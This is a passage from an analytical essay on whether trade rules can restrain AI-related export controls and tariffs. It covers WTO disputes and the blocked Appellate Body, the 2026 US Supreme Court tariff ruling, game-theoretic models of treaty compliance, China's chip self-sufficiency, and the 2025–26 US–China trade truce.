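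The ruling did not stop China from restricting other minerals. In 2016 the United States and the European Union challenged its restrictions on another group, including antimony, indium and tin. Espa (2018) notes that this was the third WTO dispute over China's raw material exports since 2009. China generally complied with the rulings. *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* counts 27 completed cases against China, of which 15 were settled and 12 ended with China carrying out a ruling. But each ruling covered only particular measures, so China could comply and then restrict something else.

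China never invoked the security exception for rare earths. *China–Rare Earths*, by Bond and Trachtman, describes an appeal entirely about Article XX. China probably avoided the security exception because it had presented the quotas as environmental policy from the start. The quotas also applied to exports to every country in peacetime, and much of the material went into glass, oil refining and consumer electronics, so China would have had difficulty showing an emergency or a link to military supply. A security defence would also have strengthened suspicions about the shipments to Japan. The case is therefore of little use in predicting the outcome of a dispute over AI chips, or over China's own mineral controls since 2023, where the government would rely on security.

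### Appeals into the void

The rare earths complainants had a working Appellate Body. It has seven seats and needs three members to hear an appeal. WTO members fill vacancies by consensus, so one government can block every appointment, and the United States has done so for years. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported the hundredth refusal, in September 2026. The WTO recorded the 102nd on 24 November, when 132 members sponsored the proposal to start filling the seats.

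The United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never negotiated. In October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The complaint predates the Trump administration, since President Obama's government blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member in 2016. It also has some merit, because the Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against "zeroing", an American method of calculating anti-dumping duties, although the United States insisted that it had never agreed to give the method up. That is a better reason to reform the tribunal than to leave it empty, since an empty tribunal deprives other members of a right of appeal that they did negotiate.

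The blockade also affects panel rulings. Members normally adopt a panel report within 60 days, but if either side appeals, they must wait for the appeal to finish. An appeal into the void never finishes because there is nobody to hear it. The report therefore does not become binding, no compliance deadline begins, and the complainant cannot get permission to retaliate.

In early 2026, the United States appealed a panel report to a body that could not hear the appeal. China had brought the case over clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law of 2022. The panel reported on 30 January, and members had to take the report off the agenda of their next meeting because of the appeal, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles; US appeals tax credits* (2026). China objected to an appeal that could not be heard. The United States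 said the report had avoided meaningful findings on China's "non-market policies" and its dominance in renewable energy. That complaint is about China's conduct and does not settle whether the tax credits were lawful.

Other states besides the United States have used this escape. India appealed two rulings on its technology tariffs, and in November 2025 the European Union and Indonesia both appealed a report on steel duties.

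A report may still have some value in negotiations. On 28 July 2026, a panel reported on China's complaint about Turkish measures on electric vehicles. The two governments have since repeatedly asked members to delay considering the report, most recently until 17 December, while they look for a settlement. Under the GATT before 1995, a losing government could likewise block a report, because adoption required consensus, but Japan allowed the 1988 ruling on its chip exports to be adopted and changed its system.

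WTO members are now discussing whether to make panel reports final. That would stop governments from blocking rulings by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, without having to revive it, but they would lose any chance to correct a panel's mistake. The United States would also have to accept binding panel rulings on its security measures, which it has refused to do.

### The interim appeal arrangement

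Some members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It uses Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets two governments agree to settle a dispute by arbitration. Participants promise in advance that arbitrators will hear any appeal of a panel report in a dispute between them, and that both sides will accept the result. They include the European Union, China, Japan, Canada, Australia and Brazil. The arrangement has worked in practice. In 2022, arbitrators used it to decide an appeal in a dispute between the European Union and Colombia over frozen fries.

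The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) could matter for AI in disputes between China and the European Union, which both belong to it. If the EU challenged a Chinese restriction on gallium, or China challenged a European restriction on lithography machines, neither could block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. The defending side could still invoke the security exception, and it would not owe compensation for past losses even if it lost.

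The arrangement binds only governments that have joined it. The United States has not, so the arrangement does not help with a complaint about American chip controls, and adding other members would not change that.

### Domestic courts

American courts stopped a set of US tariffs, which the WTO could not do. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow the president to impose tariffs. President Trump had used the act for the tariffs of April 2025 on nearly every country, and for earlier ones on Canada, Mexico and China. The act lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency, but the majority reasoned that this does not include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

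The justices decided the case on American law. The WTO agreements could not have helped the plaintiffs, because the statute by which Congress approved them bars private parties from suing on them. But domestic courts have advantages over the WTO. Five small businesses and 12 states won this case, whereas only governments can complain to the WTO. The process was also quick, with the ruling coming less than eleven months after the April tariffs.

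The ruling also led to refunds. It invalidated an estimated $165 billion or more in duties, according to Buchanan, Simeone and Mayer (2026), in *How Cos. Can Fight Consumers' Tariff Refund Class Actions*. By 23 October 2026, the customs service had reported $137.9 billion in potential and certified refunds, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied! This Week in International Trade (November 2, 2026)* (2026). The money goes to importers, so a Taiwanese manufacturer that lost American orders gets none of it, and consumers who paid higher prices are suing retailers for a share.

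The government then rebuilt the tariffs under other laws. It first imposed a 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such tariffs for 150 days. Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*, reports that monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion by March 2026. Importers therefore got some relief. The Court of International Trade, which hears American customs cases, ruled against the Section 122 tariffs in May, but an appeals court suspended that ruling and the tariffs ran for their full term, until July.

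The government next used Section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that the US Trade Representative finds unreasonable. It put duties of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 economies for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour, as News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026) reported. Importers and states have challenged the duties, and the trade court heard arguments on 30 September, according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* (2026).

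On 25 November the Trade Representative proposed broader tariffs on 14 economies, this time for excess manufacturing capacity. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) compares the rates with those the Supreme Court struck down. The table gives the figures for seven economies that matter to the AI supply chain.

| Economy | Tariff the court struck down | Proposed replacement |
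|---|---|---|
| China | 20% | 20% |
| European Union | 15% | 15% |
| Japan | 15% | 15% |
| South Korea | 15% | 15% |
| Taiwan | 20% | 15% |
| Malaysia | 19% | 18% |
| Singapore | 10% | 20%, or 10% with an agreement |

The new rates are close to the old ones, although most are upper limits that take the forced-labour duties into account and could change after hearings that begin on 25 January 2027. Justice Kavanaugh had anticipated this in his dissent, writing that other statutes might justify most of the same tariffs. The ruling did impose a procedure, since Section 301 requires an investigation, findings and public comment, but it did not require the government to keep its tariff bindings.

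The ruling does not threaten the American tariffs on chips either, because they rest on Section 232, the national security provision. The court distinguished that provision from the emergency act because Section 232 expressly mentions duties. A chip tariff can therefore be lawful in the United States and still break the American promise of zero duties on semiconductors.

Export controls are even harder to challenge in American courts. The emergency act expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" exports, and the tariff ruling did not change that power. The chip controls rest mainly on a 2018 statute that exempts export control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. An exporter can still argue that the remote-access rule exceeds the Commerce Department's powers, or that the H200 fee is an unconstitutional export tax. Congress could answer the first by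 passing a clearer law, and the government could avoid the second by dropping the fee and refusing the licence.

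## Whether states would keep the promise without a court

A trade treaty without a working court can still restrain governments if each expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing. In *The WTO*, a survey of the economic research, Bagwell and Staiger (2009) argue that an effective trade treaty has to be self-enforcing because there is no "world jail" for leaders who break the rules. Even with a working Appellate Body, the WTO relied on injured governments to retaliate.

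### Why governments sign trade treaties

The usual explanation starts from the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports. Suppose a large country puts a $10 duty on a $100 imported server. Its buyers purchase fewer servers, and the foreign makers, who cannot easily replace such a large market, cut their price to $96. Buyers now pay $106, the government collects $10, and the foreign makers bear $4 of the duty. A government that ignores foreigners' losses will set the duty higher than it would if its own country bore the whole cost. Other large countries do the same to its exporters, and they all end up with higher tariffs than they would have chosen together. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side gains by restricting trade whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both restrict it than when neither does.

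Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016), in *Is the WTO Passé?*, call this the oldest and most established theory of trade agreements. A small country cannot move world prices, so it bears the cost of its own tariffs, and the theory gives it no reason to sign a treaty with other small countries. The theory also doesn't require a treaty to end protectionism. If a government wants to favour its chipmakers and its own citizens bear the cost, other governments have nothing to bargain about. The treaty has to remove only the extra protection that a government adds because foreigners pay for part of it.

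The same reasoning applies to exports. A country that dominates the supply of a good can make foreigners pay more by restricting sales, as China did with its duties on rare earths. The 25 percent fee on H200 sales also fits the theory, to the extent that Chinese buyers bear it. A complete ban does not fit well. A government earns nothing on chips that its companies do not sell, so it must want something other than a better price when it imposes a ban.

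Another theory holds that governments sign treaties to protect themselves from their own lobbies. Bagwell and Staiger describe a model by Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare in which investors put too much money into an industry because they expect to lobby for protection later. The lobby then compensates the government for the harm that protection does, but nobody compensates it for the earlier misdirected investment. The government can avoid this loss by signing a treaty in advance, so that investors stop expecting protection. In a later version of the model, treaties liberalize trade more when capital can move easily in and out of an industry, because newcomers would soon compete away the profits from protection, which gives the lobby less to fight for. Chip factories cost billions and are of little use for anything else, so their owners are likely to fight such treaties hard.

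This theory fits China's ban on foreign chips or an American chip tariff better than it fits export controls, which the affected industry usually opposes. But a country that supplies AI chips has a related problem. A Malaysian company that builds a data centre around American hardware cannot easily switch afterwards, and it knows that Washington could then impose new conditions, so it may buy less or buy Chinese chips. The United States would gain customers if it could credibly promise not to cut them off. The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 must have made such a promise harder to believe.

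Bagwell and Staiger favour the terms-of-trade theory, partly because the commitment theory has explained less about how the GATT works. The two theories are compatible, and neither removes the need for enforcement. Under the commitment theory, for example, a lobby will not believe that its government will keep a treaty it can break without penalty.

### When it pays to keep a promise

The theory of repeated games shows when the threat of future losses is enough to make governments keep the promise. In a simple model, two governments choose each year whether to restrict trade. A government gets R from a year in which both stay open, P from a year in which both restrict, and T, the temptation, from a year in which it restricts while the other stays open. It gives next year a weight of d relative to this year. If one government restricts, the other takes L years to respond, after which both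 restrict for good.

A government that breaks the promise gains an extra T − R in each of the first L years. In every year after that it loses R − P. Adding up both streams, with each later year counting for d times the one before, gives the condition under which openness holds:

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, cheating gains 2 this year and costs 2 in every later year, so the government keeps its promise if d is at least 2/4 = 0.5. If the response takes two years, d² must be at least 0.5, which means d must be about 0.71 or higher. If the temptation T rises to 9, cheating gains 6 this year, and d must be at least 6/8 = 0.75, or about 0.87 if the response takes two years.

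| Years before the other side responds | Lowest d if T = 5 | Lowest d if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured T for a chip control, but they illustrate how a slow response and a large temptation together make breaking the promise more attractive. A government with d = 0.9 resists the smaller temptation even if nobody responds for four years. It resists the larger one if the response comes within two years, but not if it takes three. The rare earths complainants would have had to wait more than three years for permission to retaliate. An injured government can respond sooner without the WTO's permission, but then it breaks the rules too.

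Secrecy also lengthens the delay, because a government's partners must first work out what it has done. China, for example, reportedly restricted imports of the H200 through private instructions to customs officers. A treaty body that cannot enforce rulings can still help by requiring governments to publish their measures and by saying which measures break the rules. Otherwise, each side may mistake the other's lawful measure for a breach and retaliate, causing the treaty to collapse.

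The formula assumes the harshest possible punishment, a permanent end to cooperation. WTO retaliation is much milder, since it only matches the trade lost. Bagwell and Staiger interpret this limited retaliation as a way to rebalance the bargain after a shock, with the collapse of the whole system as the ultimate threat. That threat has weakened now that the United States has raised tariffs on nearly every country and the system has not collapsed.

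Retaliation by small countries is weak, so in 1965 developing countries proposed letting many governments retaliate together when a large country broke its obligations to one of them. Mexico later proposed letting a government sell another government its right to retaliate. Neither proposal alone would have stopped the American chip controls, but either would have given a country like Malaysia some bargaining power.

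### Why the temptation may be greater in AI

Governments gain more than money from restricting AI. Chips can improve weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks, so a government may accept a large commercial loss to deny them to a rival. T can therefore be high even when the restriction costs the government's own companies a great deal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says American controls forced the company to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei (The Standard, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, 2026). Huang has an obvious interest in citing a large figure. But if Washington thinks the military benefit is worth more, the loss will not change its mind.

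Concern with relative position does more damage to a treaty than it may seem. So far each government has cared only about its own payoff. Suppose instead that it subtracts a fraction k of whatever its rival gets, and that a country which stays open while the other restricts gets nothing. With the original numbers, mutual openness is then worth 3 − 3k, mutual restriction 1 − k, and cheating still 5. The condition, if the other side responds after a year, becomes:

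d ≥ (2 + 3k) / (4 + k)

At k = 0, the government still needs d = 0.5. At k = 0.5, where it minds a rival's gain half as much as it values its own, it needs d of about 0.78. At k = 1, it needs d = 1, which no government has. It then cares only about the gap between the two countries, so it places no value on openness that helps both equally.

The actual k is surely somewhere in between and differs by product. Neither government is likely to mind if the other gets cheaper chips for ranking videos. The United States exempted computing for commercial recommender systems from its remote-access rule, which fits this. Each government would mind far more about chips for training the strongest models. A treaty covering only chips for uses like ranking videos would therefore be easier to keep, if officials could tell where a chip ends up.

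A government may also believe that whoever leads in AI at the right moment will stay ahead for good. Aaronson quotes Vladimir Putin saying in 2017 that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". A government that believes this has less reason to fear retaliation, because the contest may be over before retaliation comes. If it weights next year at 0.95 but sees a 20 percent chance each year that the race will end, it gives next year's losses a weight of only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. In the example with T = 9, that is barely enough to make it keep the promise if the other side responds after one year, and too little if the response takes two. If the government also thinks that its restriction would help it win, T rises as well.

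There is some evidence against a lead of this kind. In July 2026, after nearly four years of American chip controls, China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model anyone could download. British and American government institutes tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The gap is substantial but hardly permanent. Still, if governments believe in a decisive lead, that belief undermines a treaty just as much when it is false.

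These calculations also assume that both governments prefer mutual openness to mutual restriction. If either does not, there is no dilemma for a treaty to solve. China may prefer building its own chip industry to trading freely, since Beijing first blocked the H200 chips and later let only a small number of companies buy capped quantities. But Washington was offering an older chip and could withdraw the offer at any time. Beijing may have restricted purchases only because it distrusted that offer, and it might accept a more reliable promise.

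### Dependence as a substitute for a court

Countries can also enforce a bargain by controlling things the other side cannot do without. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains that many economic networks run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. One example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure. The paper is mainly about how states coerce one another, but when two rivals each control something the other needs, each may hold back for fear of retaliation.

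In the formula, dependence lowers P, because a breakdown now stops factories as well as raising prices. If losing access to gallium and rare earths reduced P from 1 to −3, the United States would keep its promise at d = 6/12 = 0.5 even with T = 9, as it did with the smaller temptation. The response can also be quick, since officials only have to stop issuing licences. It is a better deterrent than a WTO case because it can do more damage and take effect sooner. It also requires no judge, but it does nothing for countries that have no chokepoint.

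The threat of cutting off supply also weakens over time, because a government that fears being cut off will pay for substitutes, and one that has already been cut off will pay more. Japan did this with rare earths after 2010, and China is now doing it with AI chips. Estimates of China's progress differ considerably. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a June 2026 forecast by TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. Chinese chip suppliers would have 56 percent, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would make up the other 23 percent. The table compares this forecast with other estimates collected in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) and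 with the 2026 figures from IDC, another research firm, in The Standard. An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI.

| Share of the Chinese market | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers, AI servers (TrendForce, June) | 34% | 21% (forecast) |
| Foreign suppliers, high-end AI chips (TrendForce, August) | about 55% | about 10% (forecast) |
| Nvidia, accelerators by number shipped | 55% | 34% (first half) |
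| Nvidia, accelerators (Bernstein, an investment firm) | 40% | 8% (forecast) |

The estimates count different things, and some are hard to reconcile. Huang said in May that Nvidia's share was zero, while IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of the year and did not say whether that included smuggled ones. The forecasts are also unstable. In December 2025, TrendForce had expected foreign suppliers to keep about half of the high-end market in 2026. But every estimate shows a steep fall. By IDC's count, Nvidia's shipments were down 44 percent from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

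American controls are only part of the reason. China also restricts foreign chips, so the figures don't show what buyers would choose if neither government interfered.

Counting chips also overstates China's independence, because weak and strong chips count the same. Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Chinese factories get few usable chips from each wafer at the most advanced level, and their supply of high-bandwidth memory is unreliable. Many developers also depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. For these reasons, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expects Chinese suppliers to have only about 13 percent of the world market for high-end AI accelerators in 2026. China now depends much less on foreign chips for running models than for training the best ones.

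As China builds substitutes, it becomes a less reliable partner in a bargain, while the United States becomes a more reliable one. China has less to lose from a breakdown, so its P rises and it becomes freer to restrict its own exports. If P rose from 1 to 2 in the example with T = 9, the required d would rise from 0.75 to 0.86. But the United States also gains less by cutting off a country that can supply itself. If that lowered the American T from 9 to 5, with P still at 1, the required d for the United States would be only 0.5. The model does not determine which effect is larger.

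Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thinks Beijing is growing more confident. In The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), he notes that the two governments said little about chip controls at their September meeting. In May 2024, by contrast, Chinese officials had tied progress on AI safety to the removal of those controls. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in the same article, expects China to answer any new American controls with wider restrictions on rare earths. China seems to have grown used to the old controls while still threatening to retaliate against new ones.

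That threat will also lose its force if the United States and its allies build their own refineries. A government whose chokepoint is losing value may be tempted to use it while it still works, so the years when both sides are building substitutes could be less stable than the years before. The danger is greatest if one side finishes its substitutes well ahead of the other.

Most countries will not reach the leading edge of AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most advanced models, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A middle power that loses access to American models can download a Chinese one such as Kimi K3, which reduces the harm but gives the United States no reason to fear retaliation.

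### Have trade treaties reduced protectionism?

The theory describes when a treaty could work, but economists have argued for more than twenty years over the statistical evidence on whether the GATT and the WTO have worked.

Rose (2003) began the argument with *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?*, which used almost a quarter of a million observations of trade between 175 countries from 1948 to 1999. He compared trade between pairs of members with the predictions of a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries trade from the distance between them and the size of their economies. He also accounted for common languages, borders, colonial history and other influences. Trade rose after countries joined, but no more than these other factors would predict. The estimated effect of membership was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

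Rose's method could find an effect where there was one. By the same method, the lower tariffs that rich countries grant to poor ones went with an increase in trade of 136 percent. In a companion study, he looked at trade policies directly, which is closer to the question of protectionism. He found members' policies no more open than other countries', according to NBER's *Does the World Trade Organization Actually Promote World Trade?*

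Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007) replied in *Institutions in International Relations* that Rose had put many countries in the wrong group. Most founding members extended the GATT to their colonies. Many of those colonies kept its rights and duties after independence, sometimes for decades, without formally joining. Japan traded under GATT rules from 1953 but became a member only in 1955. Some formal members had fewer rights than their membership suggested, because the treaty let existing members refuse to apply it to a newcomer. Fourteen members refused to apply it to Japan.

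Mistakes like these make a treaty's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose the treaty raises trade by 40 percent, but half of the countries counted as outsiders also enjoy its benefits. The outsiders' trade is then 20 percent higher on average, so a comparison shows members only about 17 percent ahead (1.4/1.2 ≈ 1.17). Goldstein and colleagues reclassified the countries in data from 1946 to 2004 and found that the GATT and WTO had substantially increased trade for both signatories and unofficial participants.

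Later work mostly agrees with them. In *On the Heterogeneous Trade and Welfare Effects of GATT/WTO Membership*, Felbermayr, Larch and colleagues (2022) studied manufacturing trade among 186 countries from 1980 to 2016 and estimated that membership increased trade by 38 to 101 percent on average. Unlike Rose, they included trade within each country, so they could see whether members shifted from domestic to foreign suppliers. The effects varied widely, and a few countries' exports fell. Felbermayr and colleagues found larger gains for poorer members, whereas Subramanian and Wei had earlier found large gains for rich members and weak or no gains for developing ones. A 2020 study seems to confirm Rose's original result. Membership seems to have usually increased trade, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

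Selection is a problem for all these studies because governments do not join the WTO at random. A government that has already decided to open its economy is more likely to apply, and its trade would have grown anyway. Researchers can remove permanent differences between countries by comparing each pair of countries with itself over time. But this cannot separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of the reform if a reforming government takes office, cuts its tariffs and joins within the same few years.

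The studies are also hard to apply to AI because they measure trade in all goods or all manufactures, most of which has nothing to do with security. A treaty might double trade in furniture without increasing trade in AI chips, because T is small for furniture and large for chips. The results are therefore better evidence that treaties restrain ordinary tariffs than that they would restrain export controls.

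The financial crisis of 2008–09 was another test of the system because it gave governments strong reasons to protect jobs. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, pledged to impose no new trade barriers for a year. Many of their governments imposed some anyway. World trade fell by about 12 percent in 2009, but the World Bank economists Kee, Neagu and Nicita later estimated that new tariffs and anti-dumping duties explained less than 2 percent of the fall. Governments did not repeat the tariff wars of the 1930s. WTO rules probably helped prevent them, particularly because the Appellate Body was working at the time. But governments in 2008 could also cut interest rates and spend heavily, which many in the early 1930s could not, and companies with factories in several countries lobbied against tariffs on their own components.

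Governments have restrained themselves much less since, and not only in AI-related goods. *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (2024), by Evenett, Jakubik and two colleagues, counted more than 2,500 new industrial policy measures worldwide in 2023, most of which distorted trade. Governments were more likely to act in a sector where others had already acted. They may have been retaliating, or they may have been responding to the same shortages. The count also gives a small grant the same weight as a nationwide ban.

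Fetzer, Martinez and Tao (2026), in *Running up that hill*, suggest that the subsidy race may be a prisoners' dilemma. They found that frontier technology, including AI, was the most common objective in the main industrial policy documents of China and every G7 country. They argue that WTO subsidy rules have become diplomatically impossible to enforce, because every major economy subsidises in much the same way and none wants to invite a complaint in return. On this view, governments are cooperating without a court, but only by keeping a tacit promise not to complain about each other's subsidies. The argument goes a little too far, since China has recently challenged American tax credits and Indian incentives while subsidising its own industries on a large scale.

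## Restraint by bilateral bargain: the US–China truce

Since October 2025 the United States and China have suspended some of their trade restrictions under a fixed-term understanding, which they have agreed to extend into January 2027. The press calls it a truce, and its formal name is the Kuala Lumpur Joint Arrangement, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. The truce resembles the repeated game described above, because each side can hurt the other quickly and no court can enforce the terms. It also covers minerals and technology that AI depends on, which makes it more relevant to AI than studies of trade in general.

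### The restrictions that each side traded

From 2023, China required licences to export gallium and germanium to any country, and it later added graphite and antimony. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China tightened its rules for the United States alone. It would refuse "in principle" to allow exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to American buyers, and would check more closely who was buying graphite and why, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

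Such a ban does the most harm when buyers have no other supplier. China makes nearly all the world's primary gallium but mines only 36 percent of the world's antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Buyers can also get around a ban on a single country, because a trader elsewhere can buy the metal and resell it to them.

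In April 2025, soon after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

China announced much wider export controls on 9 October 2025. It added five more rare earths, processing equipment, lithium batteries and technical know-how, and placed special restrictions on military, semiconductor and AI uses. Anyone selling on certain foreign-made products would have needed a Chinese licence if a controlled rare earth from China made up 0.1 percent or more of the product, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025). For example, a Japanese company would have had to ask Beijing before selling a listed motor to a Dutch toolmaker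 if the motor's magnet contained enough Chinese dysprosium. The controls also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan with American technology. Companies could no longer have lawfully avoided the controls by routing the metal through a third country.

The United States also had a new restriction to bargain with. Its export blacklists, such as the Entity List, had applied only to the companies they named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirements to any company at least half owned by listed parties. The bureau added their stakes together, so the rule covered a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another. This "affiliates rule" applied worldwide, but it hit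 China hard because so many Chinese companies were on the lists.

### The quarrel after Geneva

The two governments had already tried a truce that spring. On 12 May 2025, after talks in Geneva, they issued a joint statement on trade, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) described as their first in many years. They cut their tariffs on each other for 90 days, and China promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April.

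The statement did not mention chips. A day later, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. China accused the United States of undermining the Geneva consensus, and the United States accused China of delaying rare earth licences. China could argue that the Geneva promise did not cover these licences, because it required them for exports to every country and not as a countermeasure against the United States. The United States also restricted sales of chip-design software to Chinese customers. Negotiators restored the truce in London in June, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in July.

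The two sides extended the tariff pause for another 90 days in August but still added sanctions and export limits, as Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* noted that October. The affiliates rule came in September, and China's rare earth regime followed ten days later. Trump then threatened a further 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November.

### The Busan terms

Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the result in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The central bargain was to suspend export controls for a year. The United States would suspend the affiliates rule, and China would suspend the regime of 9 October. China's commerce ministry listed the two promises together in its account of the talks, reported in Xinhua's *China unveils outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade talks in Kuala Lumpur* (2025).

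The United States also halved its 20 percent "fentanyl" tariff, imposed over the drug trade, and kept another 24 percentage points of tariffs on hold. Both sides suspended the port fees they had introduced in a dispute over shipbuilding. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years. China also suspended its December 2024 minerals ban until 27 November 2026. Trump made the American tariff changes by executive order, so Congress did not vote on the bargain.

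Much of this only returned the two countries to their positions in early September. The affiliates rule was a month old when the United States agreed to suspend it, and China's regime was three weeks old. China had not planned to enforce the 0.1 percent rule until December 2025. Suspending the minerals ban was a larger concession, because that ban had been in force for almost a year.

Trading new measures for new measures gives a government that expects to bargain a reason to adopt restrictions just so it has something to give up. It may then win concessions for removing a restriction it never much wanted. Neither government has admitted doing this, but both had more reason to try it after export controls won concessions in the Busan bargain.

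### Extensions and the Board of Trade

The bargain survived the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down the American tariffs that formed part of it. China kept its own measures suspended, though it could have reinstated them by arguing that the United States no longer had anything to offer on tariffs. The American tariff threat remained, however, because the administration began replacing the tariffs under other laws almost at once.

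Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they created a Board of Trade and a separate Board of Investment, a forum for discussing investment and the obstacles to it. The Board of Trade is meant to manage trade in what the American fact sheet calls "non-sensitive goods" (Business Standard, *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran deal*), a category that excludes AI chips. China also promised to buy at least $17 billion of other American farm products a year, prorated for 2026.

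The board's first task is a plan to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods on each side. Most of these are goods such as farm products and holiday decorations, according to AP's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The White House gave the week of the September summit as the start of the board's operations, but China's commerce ministry gave 13 November as the date of its first meeting, by video. A working group on agriculture is to follow.

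Even this modest plan may conflict with the most-favoured-nation rule. Cuts that only remove the extra duties the two countries imposed on each other bring both closer to the equal treatment the rule requires. But if China charged a lower tariff on American wheat than on Canadian or Australian wheat, it would have to offer those countries the same rate. Purchase promises can also divert trade from other countries, because Chinese state buyers may order soybeans from Iowa that they would otherwise have ordered from Brazil. The US–Japan chip agreement of 1986 had a similar effect on third countries.

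On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's talks at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would be extended by two months, from 10 November to 10 January 2027. He said the two sides wanted to see whether they could do "a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The Star's *No happy ending yet* (2026) reported that experts at the Asia Society, a New York research and cultural organisation, saw the short extension as a test of Beijing. China's commerce ministry confirmed the date on 28 September and said the pause gave companies a "relatively stable and predictable policy environment", according to *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

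The pause on the minerals ban had a separate end date. On 24 November, three days before that date, China extended the pause to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, told VOA (2026) that the extension did not dismantle China's system of export controls. American buyers still need a licence for these minerals, and China still bars sales to US military users.

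### What each side has delivered

The table compares the main promises with the position at the start of December 2026.

| Promise | Position |
|---|---|
| China suspends its October 2025 rare earth regime | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China suspends its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027, with licences still required |
| US suspends the affiliates rule | First suspension ran to 9 November 2026; the truce now runs to 10 January |
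| China buys 25 million tonnes of soybeans in 2026 | On course in September, according to Bessent |
| China buys other American farm products | Behind in September, according to Bessent |
| China eases rare earth supplies to American firms | Partly kept; the US says shipments are still too low |
| Both sides cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods | Product lists exist, but the cuts are not final |

The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* that the suspended affiliates rule was to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless the bureau issued another rule. Bessent's announcement of an extension could not change the regulation by itself, so a company that relies on the suspension needs to find the official notice.

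Rare earth deliveries are the hardest promise to judge. In May the United States raised shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and China said it would address them. In September the White House was still working towards "appropriate levels" of shipments. The German investor article *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026) cites figures showing that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026, but only 9.6 percent (about 4,000 tonnes) went to the United States, its lowest share in the series.

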